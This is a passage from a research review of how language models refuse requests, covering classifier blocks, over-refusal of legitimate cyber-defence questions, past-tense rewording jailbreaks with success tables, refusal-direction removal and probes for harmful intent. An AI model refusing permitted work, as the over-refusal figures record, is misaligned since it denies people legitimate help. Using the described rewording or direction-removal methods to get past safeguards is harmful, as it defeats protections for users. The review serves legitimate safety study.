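Some refusals come from classifiers that companies run to block requests before the model can answer them. Jordan's refusal rates leave out these blocks, which sometimes outnumber the model's own refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a classifier blocked 17 per cent of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6 per cent. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) blamed a classifier for refusals of innocent biology questions sent to Claude Opus 4, including a request for a plan for studying synthetic biology. In RefusalBench, 99.8 per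 cent of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues concluded that these refusals probably reflect the route to the model rather than its weights. A classifier that reacts to biology can make a model appear to follow rule A when the model's own refusals follow rule B.

### Alarming words in legitimate requests

People who defend computer networks need to discuss attacks. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests that students had made to language models during a cyber-defence competition, where every task was legitimate. The study covered three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of those that did not.

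Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted requests by keyword, so the groups may also differ in what the students asked for. Refusal rates ranged from 44 per cent for making systems harder to attack to zero for analysing logs. Keywords predicted refusal poorly, with an AUROC of 0.57, while text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole request, reached 0.83. The models were therefore doing more than matching words. But an embedding mixes topic, action and style, so this result doesn't show which of them mattered.

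The models refused more often when students stated a legitimate purpose. They refused 21.8 per cent of the requests in which students mentioned the competition or said they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6 per cent of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent. Perhaps the models had learned that people who claim authorisation are often lying. Neither rule accounts for this drop, because removing the statements didn't change the topic or the requested action.

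*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested small open models on requests that varied harm and alarming vocabulary independently. Refusal depended mainly on harm, though alarming words also caused the models to refuse some harmless requests. Together with the newer XSTest scores, this result makes it hard to argue that refusal depends on keywords alone.

### The past tense

In the best-known experiment on wording, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each of 100 harmful requests into a question about the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged any of the answers harmful. They then repeated the experiment in the future tense.

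| Model | Direct request (%) | Past tense (%) | Future tense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |

Allowing 20 attempts exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but a single past-tense attempt succeeded for 57 per cent of requests to GPT-4o. A stricter judge, based on Llama-3 70B, put the success rate for GPT-4o after 20 attempts at 65 per cent instead of 88.

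These models are now old. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found that past-tense rewording still works on image generators, including OpenAI's recent GPT-Image-2, and that the future tense again works less well. For chat models, the closest recent figures come from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), in which one-shot persuasive rewording succeeded in 0.4 to 7.6 per cent of attempts against three Claude models. This suggests rewording has become much less reliable against at least some chat models, but persuasion is a different technique, so the figures don't show how well the past tense alone would work.

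### A disguised request or a historical question?

A question about how people once did something asks for an account of the past, so the past tense changes the request's intent rather than hiding it, even if the user's purpose stays the same. On this reading, the model has understood the question correctly. The answer can still be dangerous because, for some subjects, a full account of how people did something also serves as a set of instructions.

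The differences between categories fit this explanation. Rewording worked almost every time on hacking, fraud and economic harm, where the user wants a method. It worked less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, where many requests are presumably for a finished piece of writing, and someone asking about the past isn't requesting one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that highly specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, were harder to convert. They explain the category differences another way, suggesting that harassment and sexual content involve more conspicuous words, which may be enough to trigger refusal. In that case, the model would be applying rule A to some topics and rule B to others.

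OpenAI's o1 models provide a little more evidence, because they reason in writing before they answer and show the user a summary. In successful attacks, the summary often described the request as something that might be harmful and then treated it as a historical matter. The model had apparently detected the dangerous topic but classified the action differently. This also fits the account by Farzam and colleagues, in which the model still recognises harm but framing reduces the weight of that recognition. Many of o1's answers were also less useful to an attacker, for instance giving general information when the original request had asked for a finished product.

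Historical framing can't be the whole explanation, because the future tense also raised the success rate, to 61 per cent on GPT-4o. Changing a command into a question may account for part of the increase. The examples that Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave GPT-3.5 Turbo to imitate all turn commands into questions, so a useful control would have been the same questions in the present tense. The exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where success rates of 53 per cent for the past tense and 5 per cent for the future suggest that the past tense itself made most of the difference.

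### Repairing the gap, and what it cost

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own explanation is that refusal training contained too few past-tense examples. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested the model on the other 50 requests. They also measured over-refusal on JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which match the harmful ones by topic.

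| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

The repair generalised to requests that weren't in the training data, so the model could learn to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. But when the attack was stopped completely, the model also refused about a fifth of the harmless requests on the same topics.

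This matches the prediction from the toy rules that models which answer harmless questions on dangerous topics will be the most vulnerable to disguised harmful ones. Models without the extra training show the same pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 3 per cent of the harmless requests and complied with 74 per cent of the attacks, while Llama-3 8B refused 19 per cent and complied with 27 per cent. The result also fits the gaps in the training data. The new examples showed the model that it should refuse past-tense questions about dangerous topics, but apparently none of the added data was chosen to show which historical questions about those topics it should answer. Giving more weight to the topic was therefore an easy way to fit the new examples.

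A model that has become more cautious about everything would show the same trade-off. Testing ordinary requests would distinguish the two explanations. A model that follows rule A refuses too much only when the topic is dangerous, whereas a model that keeps rule B but whose threshold falls from 1.5 to 0.9 will refuse to explain how to make bread, which scores 1. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured over-refusal only on topics that also appear in harmful requests, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right. Refusal training can cause general caution, as it did in an experiment by Xue and colleagues, where it led a model to reject school maths problems.

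### Refusal under robot control

An experimenter can also keep the topic and action the same and change the form of the output. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, five unsafe tabletop tasks to carry out with a two-armed robot. One instruction was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The other four sounded ordinary but were hazardous, such as putting a can, which held compressed air, on a burner.

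In the text version, a user named the objects and asked for step-by-step instructions, and the models refused 73 per cent of the time. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they refused 25 per cent of the time when they wrote code for it and 19 per cent when they watched camera images and moved its grippers themselves. On a real robot, models refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials of gripper control. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused all the text requests, never refused when it controlled the real robot.

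The problem was partly visual, because GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll. In terms of the toy rules, it failed to identify the topic, so neither rule would lead to a refusal.

However, Sun and colleagues also ran a simulated version in which the prompt listed the objects. For the tasks with the burner, a toaster and a battery, the models refused 172 of 210 requests when they were told they controlled a robot and had to describe their plan in text. When they actually controlled the grippers with the same list of objects, they never refused. The models had the same information about the topic and the action in both cases.

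On the real robot, the models never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in the 174 runs in which they agreed to heat the can, although the same models cited these dangers in text. "Can" is a harmless topic and "put on the burner" is a harmless action, so the model has to work out what happens when the two are combined. Writing a plan may encourage it to do that, while moving a gripper step by step may not. If so, the model failed to combine the parts, which the composition view can accommodate.

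The doll result is harder to explain that way. With the objects listed, GPT-5.6 Sol refused in every text sample. As the robot's controller, it identified the doll as the target and attempted the stabbing in every trial. It had read both parts correctly, and the task required no difficult inference about consequences. Neither rule predicts the change, because both calculate a score from the request alone, regardless of how the model will respond. Stabbing a doll doesn't hurt anyone, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, so the result is interesting for its inconsistency. Their study also used one wording per task and only five simulated trials for each combination of model, task and type of control. The overall drop is large enough to be credible despite those limits, but the results for single tasks are less certain.

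### Different mechanisms, same answers

Rule B describes the answers of most current models better than rule A does, with exceptions such as Grok on dangerous proteins. This doesn't show that those models represent topic and intent separately. A model might instead have learned one feature for each dangerous pairing it met in training, such as "instructions for making weapons" or "instructions for fraud". It would refuse to explain how to make a bomb but answer a question about the history of bombs, as would a model that represents topic and intent separately. Jordan's 263 successful rewrites are equally compatible with a model that detects requests for usable content on any topic and with one that responds to how closely a request resembles the examples it learned to refuse.

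The answers also don't show which quantity has changed. Jordan's main experiment used 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about an institution, such as which of its kind was worst at admitting mistakes. Claude Opus 5 answered 29 per cent of the time when the question came first, and 66 per cent when it followed a more extreme version designed to draw a refusal. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same change reduced the rate from 25 to 2 per cent. The final question was worded identically in both cases, so no fixed rule based only on that question could produce both rates. The earlier exchange might have changed how the models read the question, or how much harm they would tolerate.

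Rewording requests in the past tense leaves the same uncertainty. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that it works because models represent the past and present differently, whereas they represent the same idea in two languages similarly. But they measured only answers, and a model would comply whether it classifies the intent as historical, detects the harm but gives it less weight, or detects the harm fully but fails to act on it. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the model's activations before and after the rewording.

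## Probes: can harm be read separately from topic?

To find out what rewording does inside a model, researchers need to read harm, topic or intent from its activations. They usually do this with probes, and several studies have trained probes that detect harmful requests almost perfectly. But the composition view needs a probe that gives "make a bomb" a high score because of what the request asks for, and not just because bombs are dangerous or because the request resembles others in the training set.

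### Near-perfect scores on broad collections

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports the widest search for a harm direction, covering 12 small models from four families. Each family supplied a base model (pretrained only), an instruction-tuned model, and an "abliterated" model, whose refusal direction had been removed. For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The average AUROC was 0.982, and it stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 on two harmful collections not used in the fitting. The abliterated models scored within 0.003 of the instruction-tuned ones, so whatever the direction picks up doesn't depend on the refusal direction. The harm direction was also present in the base models, so it doesn't come from refusal training.

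In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harm into 55 subcategories, such as weapons, employment scams and racial hate, and trained a separate probe for each on only 10 harmful prompts and 10 Alpaca instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes averaged 90 per cent accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. Average accuracy fell to 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, when the harmful prompts came from a different collection and the harmless ones were school maths problems.

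The 55 directions were nearly the same. In all but one layer, a single direction captured at least 95 per cent of their variance. This looks like evidence for a general representation of harm, because if each probe had mainly learned its own topic, the weapons direction should have differed from the one for employment scams. But all the probes also used the same kind of harmless examples, so the common direction may simply separate the harmful collection from Alpaca. When Shah and colleagues listed the ten words that scored highest on each probe, the lists for weapons and data theft shared nine, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

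*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a more recent study, makes the strongest claim, concluding that Llama-3.1-8B holds safety information in linearly separable form. Its probes scored 99 per cent on one benchmark and 83 to 84 per cent on two others, measured by F1, which penalises both missed requests and false alarms. But the probes had 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on one of the model's activation vectors needs about 4,000, so they may have learned a nonlinear boundary.

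A high AUROC shows that some feature separates two sets of prompts, but that feature may not be harm. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did. Final punctuation alone gave an AUROC above 0.99, better than the harm direction, so Llorente-Saguer removed it before fitting anything. Topic is much harder to remove, and when only the harmful requests have dangerous topics, a probe that uses only topic can get a perfect score, as can rule A and rule B.

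AUROC can also make a detector look more useful than it is. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, Llorente-Saguer's directions missed about a fifth of the harmful ones. ShieldGemma, a commercial-scale safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same data but missed 70 per cent of the harmful prompts.

The direction a probe finds depends on how the experimenter reads the activations. Llorente-Saguer condensed each prompt into one vector in two ways, by taking the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens and by taking the activations at the last token. In the four instruction-tuned models, the two methods gave directions about 73 degrees apart, and deleting the last-token direction barely affected detection by the other method. Both directions detect harm well, but at most one can be the model's single harm direction, and the model may not use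 either.

### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues investigated what such probes respond to. For each of seven models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that fits the widest-margin boundary between classes, on the last token's activations in the last layer. Accuracy was above 98 per cent when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts.

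They then tested the probes on new collections. Probes trained on one harmful collection detected between 0 and 43 per cent of the prompts in two other harmful collections, and correctly classified 79 to 95 per cent of a new set of harmless instructions. The probes therefore classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, whether or not they were harmful. Changing the layer, the type of classifier or the stage of the model's training made little difference.

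These figures are weaker evidence against the probes than they look. Each test collection was entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so accuracy depends on where the threshold falls. A probe can score every harmful prompt in a new collection above every harmless one and still classify all the harmful prompts as harmless, if all the scores have shifted below the threshold. This may partly explain why Llorente-Saguer, who measured ranking, found that directions transferred well.

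For comparison, a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short phrases occur, scored 84 to 100 per cent on the original task, and usually more than 95. The task could therefore be solved by counting words and phrases, though this doesn't prove that the probes did so.

The experiment that changed "make a bomb" to "make a bread" tested this more directly. The probes wrongly flagged many of the harmless requests, which share an intent with the harmful ones. Most of these false alarms stopped when GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests, even though the person still wanted to make bread. The probes had therefore been responding more to the usual phrasing of a harmful request than to the action it asked for.

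XSTest covers the opposite case, with prompts that use an alarming verb about an innocent topic, like the one about killing a Python process. The probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of its harmless prompts. So one half of a harmful request was often enough to trigger the probes, the phrasing in one experiment and the alarming word in the other. They could therefore flag a request to make a bomb without combining "make" with "bomb".

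GPT-4o also wrote the bread prompts, and its instructions were to use replacements that sounded like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some of the resulting prompts presumably made little sense, and it is hard to say how a probe that detects harm should score them.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly at least 96 per cent of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to capture that understanding. They may be right, but this test is weak evidence because the prompts came from the same broad collections in which topic is nearly enough to tell whether a prompt is safe.

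### A network that has learned nothing

A probe that detects a concept the model has learned should fail on an untrained model. Maruyama and Pace tested this with 39 saved checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint they computed a direction for each of seven categories of harm, using 1,000 harmful prompts per category and an equal number from Alpaca.

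The AUROC was about 0.9 even near initialisation, when the network's weights were essentially random. This is possible because a random network still gives each word its own vector, and a direction through those vectors can pick out words that are common in one collection and rare in the other.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model reword the test prompts. Early scores for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but those for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum, so the rewording had left some cue in place.

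The prompts from the bread experiment gave a cleaner result. When a direction was used to separate harmful requests from harmless ones with the same grammar, the AUROC was near chance at initialisation and rose during training. This is better evidence that the model learned something relevant to harm, because neither phrasing nor the familiar vocabulary of the training collections was enough to separate the requests. However, bombs and bread are different topics, so the model may have learned only which topics are dangerous.

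Using GPT-4o's reworded versions as the harmless set brought back the high early scores. The rewording had evidently introduced a new difference in style, which a probe could use to separate the sets without detecting harm. Some of the recovery that Wang and colleagues saw after rewording may therefore come from the new style, not just from the loss of the old phrasing.

The seven categories never merged into one direction. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to a general harm direction throughout training, while privacy violations stayed much further away. This conflicts with Shah and colleagues' finding that the categories nearly collapsed into one direction. The OLMo result is probably more reliable because it is based on 100 times as many harmful prompts per category. If topic and harm are partly entangled, we would expect a harm direction with topic-specific parts.

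### Same topic, different action

Schwarz kept the topic and changed the action, the reverse of the bread experiment. Language models drafted pairs of requests on the same topic, one asking for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work such as analysis, moderation or authorised defence. Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand and kept 450, in four sets. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the requests without seeing his labels and agreed on 94 per cent of them. It rated the topics as matching in 93 per cent of its comparisons but the form of the request as matching in only 72 per cent, so some pairs differ in more than the action.

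The main probes resembled Llorente-Saguer's. Schwarz took the difference in means between 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, using the highest value of each coordinate across tokens. He set each threshold to catch about 95 per cent of a separate batch of AdvBench requests, then applied each probe and its threshold unchanged to the pairs. The table shows the results for the main set of 70 pairs.

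| Model | AUROC, broad collections | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in which the harmful request scored higher | Harmful requests caught (%) | Harmless partners blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 94 | 81 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 100 | 97 |
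| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 94 | 69 |

Used as a filter, the Llama probe would block 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. Results on the other 380 pairs were similar, with 47 to 100 per cent of the harmless requests blocked.

Yet within a pair, the harmful request usually scored higher. The probes' scores did depend on the action, but they varied much more with the topic. Rule A, which scores requests as 2t + 0.5a, shows how this can happen. Say one pair is about bombs, with t = 1, and another is about a milder topic, with t = 0.5, where a is 1 for the harmful request and 0 for its partner. The bomb requests score 2.5 and 2, and the milder ones score 1.5 and 1. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but the harmless question about bombs still outscores the harmful request on the milder topic. The AUROC is 0.75, and no threshold separates the two classes.

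Schwarz also shuffled the harmless partners among pairs in the same general category and compared scores again. The harmful request scored higher in 71 to 88 per cent of these comparisons, down from 83 to 93 per cent with the true partners. The drop was clear in four of the five models. We would expect this drop if two requests on the same specific topic share part of their score, but shared wording would have the same effect. Schwarz draws no conclusion about the cause.

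Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. With a new threshold chosen using some of the matched pairs, the two error rates still averaged 23 to 33 per cent on the rest.

Other classifiers made the opposite mistake. Schwarz trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a small neural network on the same 200 prompts, and set their thresholds by the same rule. These classifiers blocked at most 21 per cent of harmless partners but caught only 20 to 67 per cent of harmful requests. All of these probes were nearly perfect on the broad collections. The training data didn't determine how to treat two requests on the same dangerous topic, just as the three labelled requests fit both rule A and rule B.

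Still, the activations contained information beyond vocabulary. Classifiers he trained on word and character counts from the same 200 prompts scored 0.98 to 0.99 on the broad collections but only 0.54 to 0.57 on the matched pairs, barely above guessing.

### Why the XSTest results conflict

Schwarz's main probes blocked at most three of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, at the same thresholds that blocked most of the harmless partners. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the same prompts. Schwarz also tested a detector that reads the reply as the model writes it, and it did as badly on XSTest as Wang and colleagues' probes.

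| Probe | Training data | What it reads | Threshold | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Harmful collections against general instructions | Last token, last layer | The classifier's own boundary | 40 to 80 |
| Schwarz, main probes | 100 AdvBench requests, 100 Alpaca instructions | Highest value of each coordinate across tokens, at a layer chosen for each model | Catches about 95% of AdvBench | 0 to 1.2 |
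| Schwarz, reply detector | Example activations from 43 categories of request | Early tokens of the model's reply | Zero | 63 to 70 |

The choice of layer probably matters least, since Wang and colleagues found similar failures on new collections at the first, middle and last layers.

The choice of threshold could explain much of the difference in results. AdvBench requests score far above ordinary instructions, and Schwarz put his threshold near the top of this wide gap, just below most of the AdvBench scores. A support vector machine puts its boundary in the middle. Moderately suspicious prompts that score between the two would be classified as harmless under Schwarz's threshold but harmful by the support vector machine.

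Training data also matters, because AdvBench consists of direct instructions, while many XSTest prompts are short questions. A probe that had learned AdvBench's style would therefore not flag them. Schwarz's detectors based on word and character counts support this explanation. They flagged only 5 and 1 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts, respectively, but 66 and 80 per cent of the harmless partners. A detector can therefore pass XSTest without access to the model, so passing is weak evidence that a probe detects what a request means.

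The matched requests were also longer, at 20 to 38 words each. The highest value tends to be higher across many tokens than across a few, so length might have pushed both members of a pair over the threshold. Length wouldn't explain the results of the reply detector, which flagged XSTest heavily.

The way a probe combines information across tokens can be enough to cause false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that monitor conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. Earlier probes gave most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so a few technical terms could cause a harmless discussion between experts to be flagged. This happened even when the training data included plenty of harmless conversations in the same field. The paper's new probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and then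 averages the eight highest windows, which stops one word from deciding the result. Its training also penalised isolated spikes in harmless conversations. With false alarms fixed at 1 per cent, it caught about 36 per cent more harmful exchanges than the best comparable probes.

Reading only the last token avoids that problem, but *Before the Last Token* (2026) found that text surrounding a harmful request can keep the relevant signal from reaching a last-token probe.

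*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses XSTest in a more informative way, by training probes on it. Because the suite's harmful prompts use the same alarming words as its harmless ones, a probe can't separate the two by detecting the word "kill". Tsatsos trained probes on seven groups of prompts and tested them on the eighth, so they were always tested on unfamiliar types of prompt. In four base models the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text.

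That is good evidence that models represent more than alarming vocabulary before any refusal training. The probes' advantage was less secure on OR-Bench, which wasn't used to train them. They scored 0.67 to 0.84 there, against 0.64 for the text classifier, and flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of OR-Bench's.

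### What matched training can and can't show

Activations can contain the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests even when probes trained on broad data transfer poorly. When Schwarz trained probes on some of the 70 matched pairs and tested them on the others, the AUROC was between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models he tried. The same probes reached 0.93 to 0.98 on two of the other sets. Logistic regression did as well as the more flexible classifiers, so a single direction could separate harmful from legitimate requests across many topics. We would expect this result if the models represented intent independently of topic.

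But a classifier trained on word counts from the same pairs reached 0.955. In a separate comparison, adding activations to a text-based classifier did not measurably improve its predictions. Matching removes the topic as a clue, but the two requests in a pair still ask for different actions. A classifier can learn from the wording that requests to analyse, moderate or prevent something are usually harmless.

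Learning this is arguably legitimate, because intent is the action requested in the text, but it makes the high AUROC weaker evidence about the model. The OLMo checkpoints show that even a random network preserves the identity of words, so a probe might reach much of the 0.98 on an untrained model. Running the matched pairs through an untrained network would show how much, but Schwarz didn't do that.

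His best evidence for separability may instead come from probes fitted without any matched pairs. He fitted them to about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, 24 of them harmful, and adjusted the direction to discount the ways activations normally vary. On the 70 pairs, the AUROC was between 0.945 and 0.974, and the harmful request scored higher in every pair in all three models. With thresholds he set on other requests from the same 43 categories, the probes flagged 94 to 97 per cent of harmful requests and 16 to 26 per cent of their harmless partners. On the remaining sets, they flagged 81 to 91 per cent of harmful requests and 5 to 14 per cent of harmless partners.

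This result is far better than those of the main probes, although Schwarz chose the method for this test after seeing that it ranked the pairs well. He also changed the training data, the pooling and the prompt format together, so it isn't clear which change helped. Broader training data is a plausible explanation, since a probe trained on many kinds of harmful and harmless requests is less likely to use one collection's style or topics as a sign of harm.

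The model itself judged harm more accurately than the main probe. Schwarz showed Qwen 2.5 32B both requests in each of 151 pairs and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. It chose correctly in both orders for 144 pairs, while the probe ranked 132 correctly. The comparison favours the model, which was given both requests together, but it suggests that the model can use information that a broadly trained probe misses.

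These results don't settle whether a model combines topic with intent. A probe can separate the broad collections by topic alone, and it can separate matched pairs by action alone, without using information about what the action applies to. XSTest's contrasts mostly keep the alarming verb and change its object, so a probe that succeeds there is using some information about the object. Together, Tsatsos and Schwarz make a reasonable case that activations carry usable information about both halves of a request, though they used different probes and mostly different models.

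A test of whether a model combines topic and intent would need requests whose harmfulness can't be predicted from either one alone. For example, giving someone a poison is harmful and withholding it is not, while the reverse is true of an antidote. If the model's activations were only the sum of a topic part and an intent part, no linear probe could label all four cases correctly. A probe that did so on unfamiliar examples of the same pattern would therefore be evidence that the model had already combined topic and intent in some way other than adding them.

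## Steering experiments: is harmfulness separate from refusal, and from topic?

Steering, unlike probing, can show that a direction affects a model's answers, but the effect can have several explanations. A vector that makes a model refuse a harmless request might make the model judge the request harmful, make the topic seem dangerous, or just trigger the words of a refusal.

### The refusal direction

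Most of this work builds on the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. They computed a difference in means at every layer and at each token position after the user's instruction. They tested each vector on a small validation set and kept the one that best prevented refusal when they removed it and caused refusal when they added it, with little other change to the model. They removed the chosen direction at every layer and token, but added it only at the layer it came from.

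Both effects held across 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. One steered model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous. The vector may have made the model judge yoga harmful, or the model may have started to refuse and then generated a reason to match.

Refusal didn't depend entirely on this direction, at least in Llama 2. With the direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 80 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests when it ran without its system prompt, but only 23 per cent with the prompt. The Qwen models that Arditi and colleagues tested showed no such gap.

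Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated the removal on twelve small models built from three pretraining runs on the same data. On average, the share of plain harmful requests that the models didn't refuse rose from 26 to 94 per cent. Directions from different pretraining runs were almost perpendicular, and removing one run's direction from another run's model had almost no effect. After the researchers rotated the direction to fit the other model's activations, removing it worked about 90 per cent as well as removing that model's own. So pretraining had produced something similar in all three runs, but in a different direction in each.

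### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the instruction's last token cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the last token of the full prompt cluster by whether the model refuses. They chose these two positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the formatting tokens after the instruction were missing, which suggested that refusal forms after the instruction ends.

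The researchers used plain requests, with no jailbreaks. They defined a harmful cluster and a harmless cluster from the requests the model had handled correctly, then checked which cluster the mishandled requests fell into. At the instruction's last token, even harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused fell into the harmless cluster. None of the neighbouring positions they tried grouped requests by harm in this way.

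The wrongly refused requests are more informative about the composition view. When models refuse harmless requests, it is usually because the requests resemble harmful ones, often in topic. If the signal detected only dangerous topics, it should have put many of these requests in the harmful cluster.

Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the instruction's last token. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two were nearly perpendicular. Reblitz-Richardson later found a similar cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model.

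### The reply inversion task

Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't show that the two did different things. Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which identifying a request as harmful and refusing it would lead to different answers. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No".

An unsteered model normally says "No" about a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues concluded that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement and that the refusal direction mostly produces a refusal without changing that judgement.

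In a published exchange, a reader asked whether the "refusal rate" plotted for this task was the share of "No" replies, and Zhao and colleagues confirmed that it was. The reader objected that a model that says "No" has answered the question, whereas a refusal would decline to answer it. If so, the refusal direction had failed to cause refusal. The researchers replied that they named the direction for its main effect, eliciting the words that models use when refusing, and that this may be shallower than a decision to decline. They added that when the two replies are not prescribed, a steered model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes says something like "No".

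The exchange shows a weakness in the half of the result about the refusal direction, because "No" is both the correct reply for a harmless request and a typical refusal word. If the refusal direction made the model judge the request harmful, it might also push the reply towards "No" and hide the change. The other half is stronger, because a vector that only triggered refusal would push the reply away from "Certainly".

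Reblitz-Richardson's replication supports that half for one model. Adding a harm direction reversed 33 per cent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it initially reversed 23 per cent. When he repeated the Llama test with vectors of equal size and a random direction for comparison, the harm direction reversed none and pushed replies towards "safe".

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by which cluster its activation is closer to. Overall, they found it comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. It did particularly well on jailbreaks that use persuasion, where the version built on Qwen2 was 75 per cent accurate, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3.

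They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harm signal barely changed. Latent Guard could therefore still flag requests that the altered model would answer. This is good evidence that the harm signal can be separated from refusal.

It is weaker evidence that the signal represents harm independently of topic, because a detector that responded mostly to dangerous subjects would also survive the fine-tuning and catch a persuasive request for something dangerous. Schwarz's matched pairs would be a useful test, because his broadly trained probes blocked most of the harmless requests on sensitive topics.

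### How much of the harm direction is topic?

Zhao and colleagues computed harmfulness and refusal directions separately for different categories of risk. The harmfulness directions varied more across categories than the refusal directions did. This suggests that harm signals partly specific to a topic feed into a more general refusal step, since a single harm signal that ignored topic should have produced nearly the same harmfulness direction for every category. Maruyama and Pace's result for OLMo 3 also supports this, because their seven categories of harm never merged into one direction.

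However, the method could produce this variation by itself. Suppose a model's activations are exact sums of a topic part and an intent part, and an experimenter subtracts the average for ordinary requests from the average for harmful requests about weapons. The result is

[u(weapons) − u(ordinary topics)] + [u(harmful intents) − u(ordinary intents)]

Replacing weapons with fraud changes the topic part of the direction even if the intent part stays the same. The directions would then differ between categories, although the model represented intent the same way in each. Subtracting harmless requests about weapons from harmful ones would cancel the topic part and leave only the intent.

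### The last-token confound

Chang and colleagues found that a harm direction may reflect something simpler than topic. They took 75 pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, three for each of 25 selections of training data, and gave all the resulting models the same safety training. They then computed a harm direction at the instruction's last token, as Zhao and colleagues had done, and scored several thousand prompts along that direction.

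In 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of that last token explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the scores. The likely cause was punctuation, since 84 per cent of the harmful instructions that defined the direction ended in a word rather than a punctuation mark, compared with 19 per cent of the harmless ones. (In Llorente-Saguer's data, by contrast, the harmful prompts were the ones with full stops.) In the other four runs, the last token explained only 3 to 5 per cent of the variation, and nobody knows what the direction measured.

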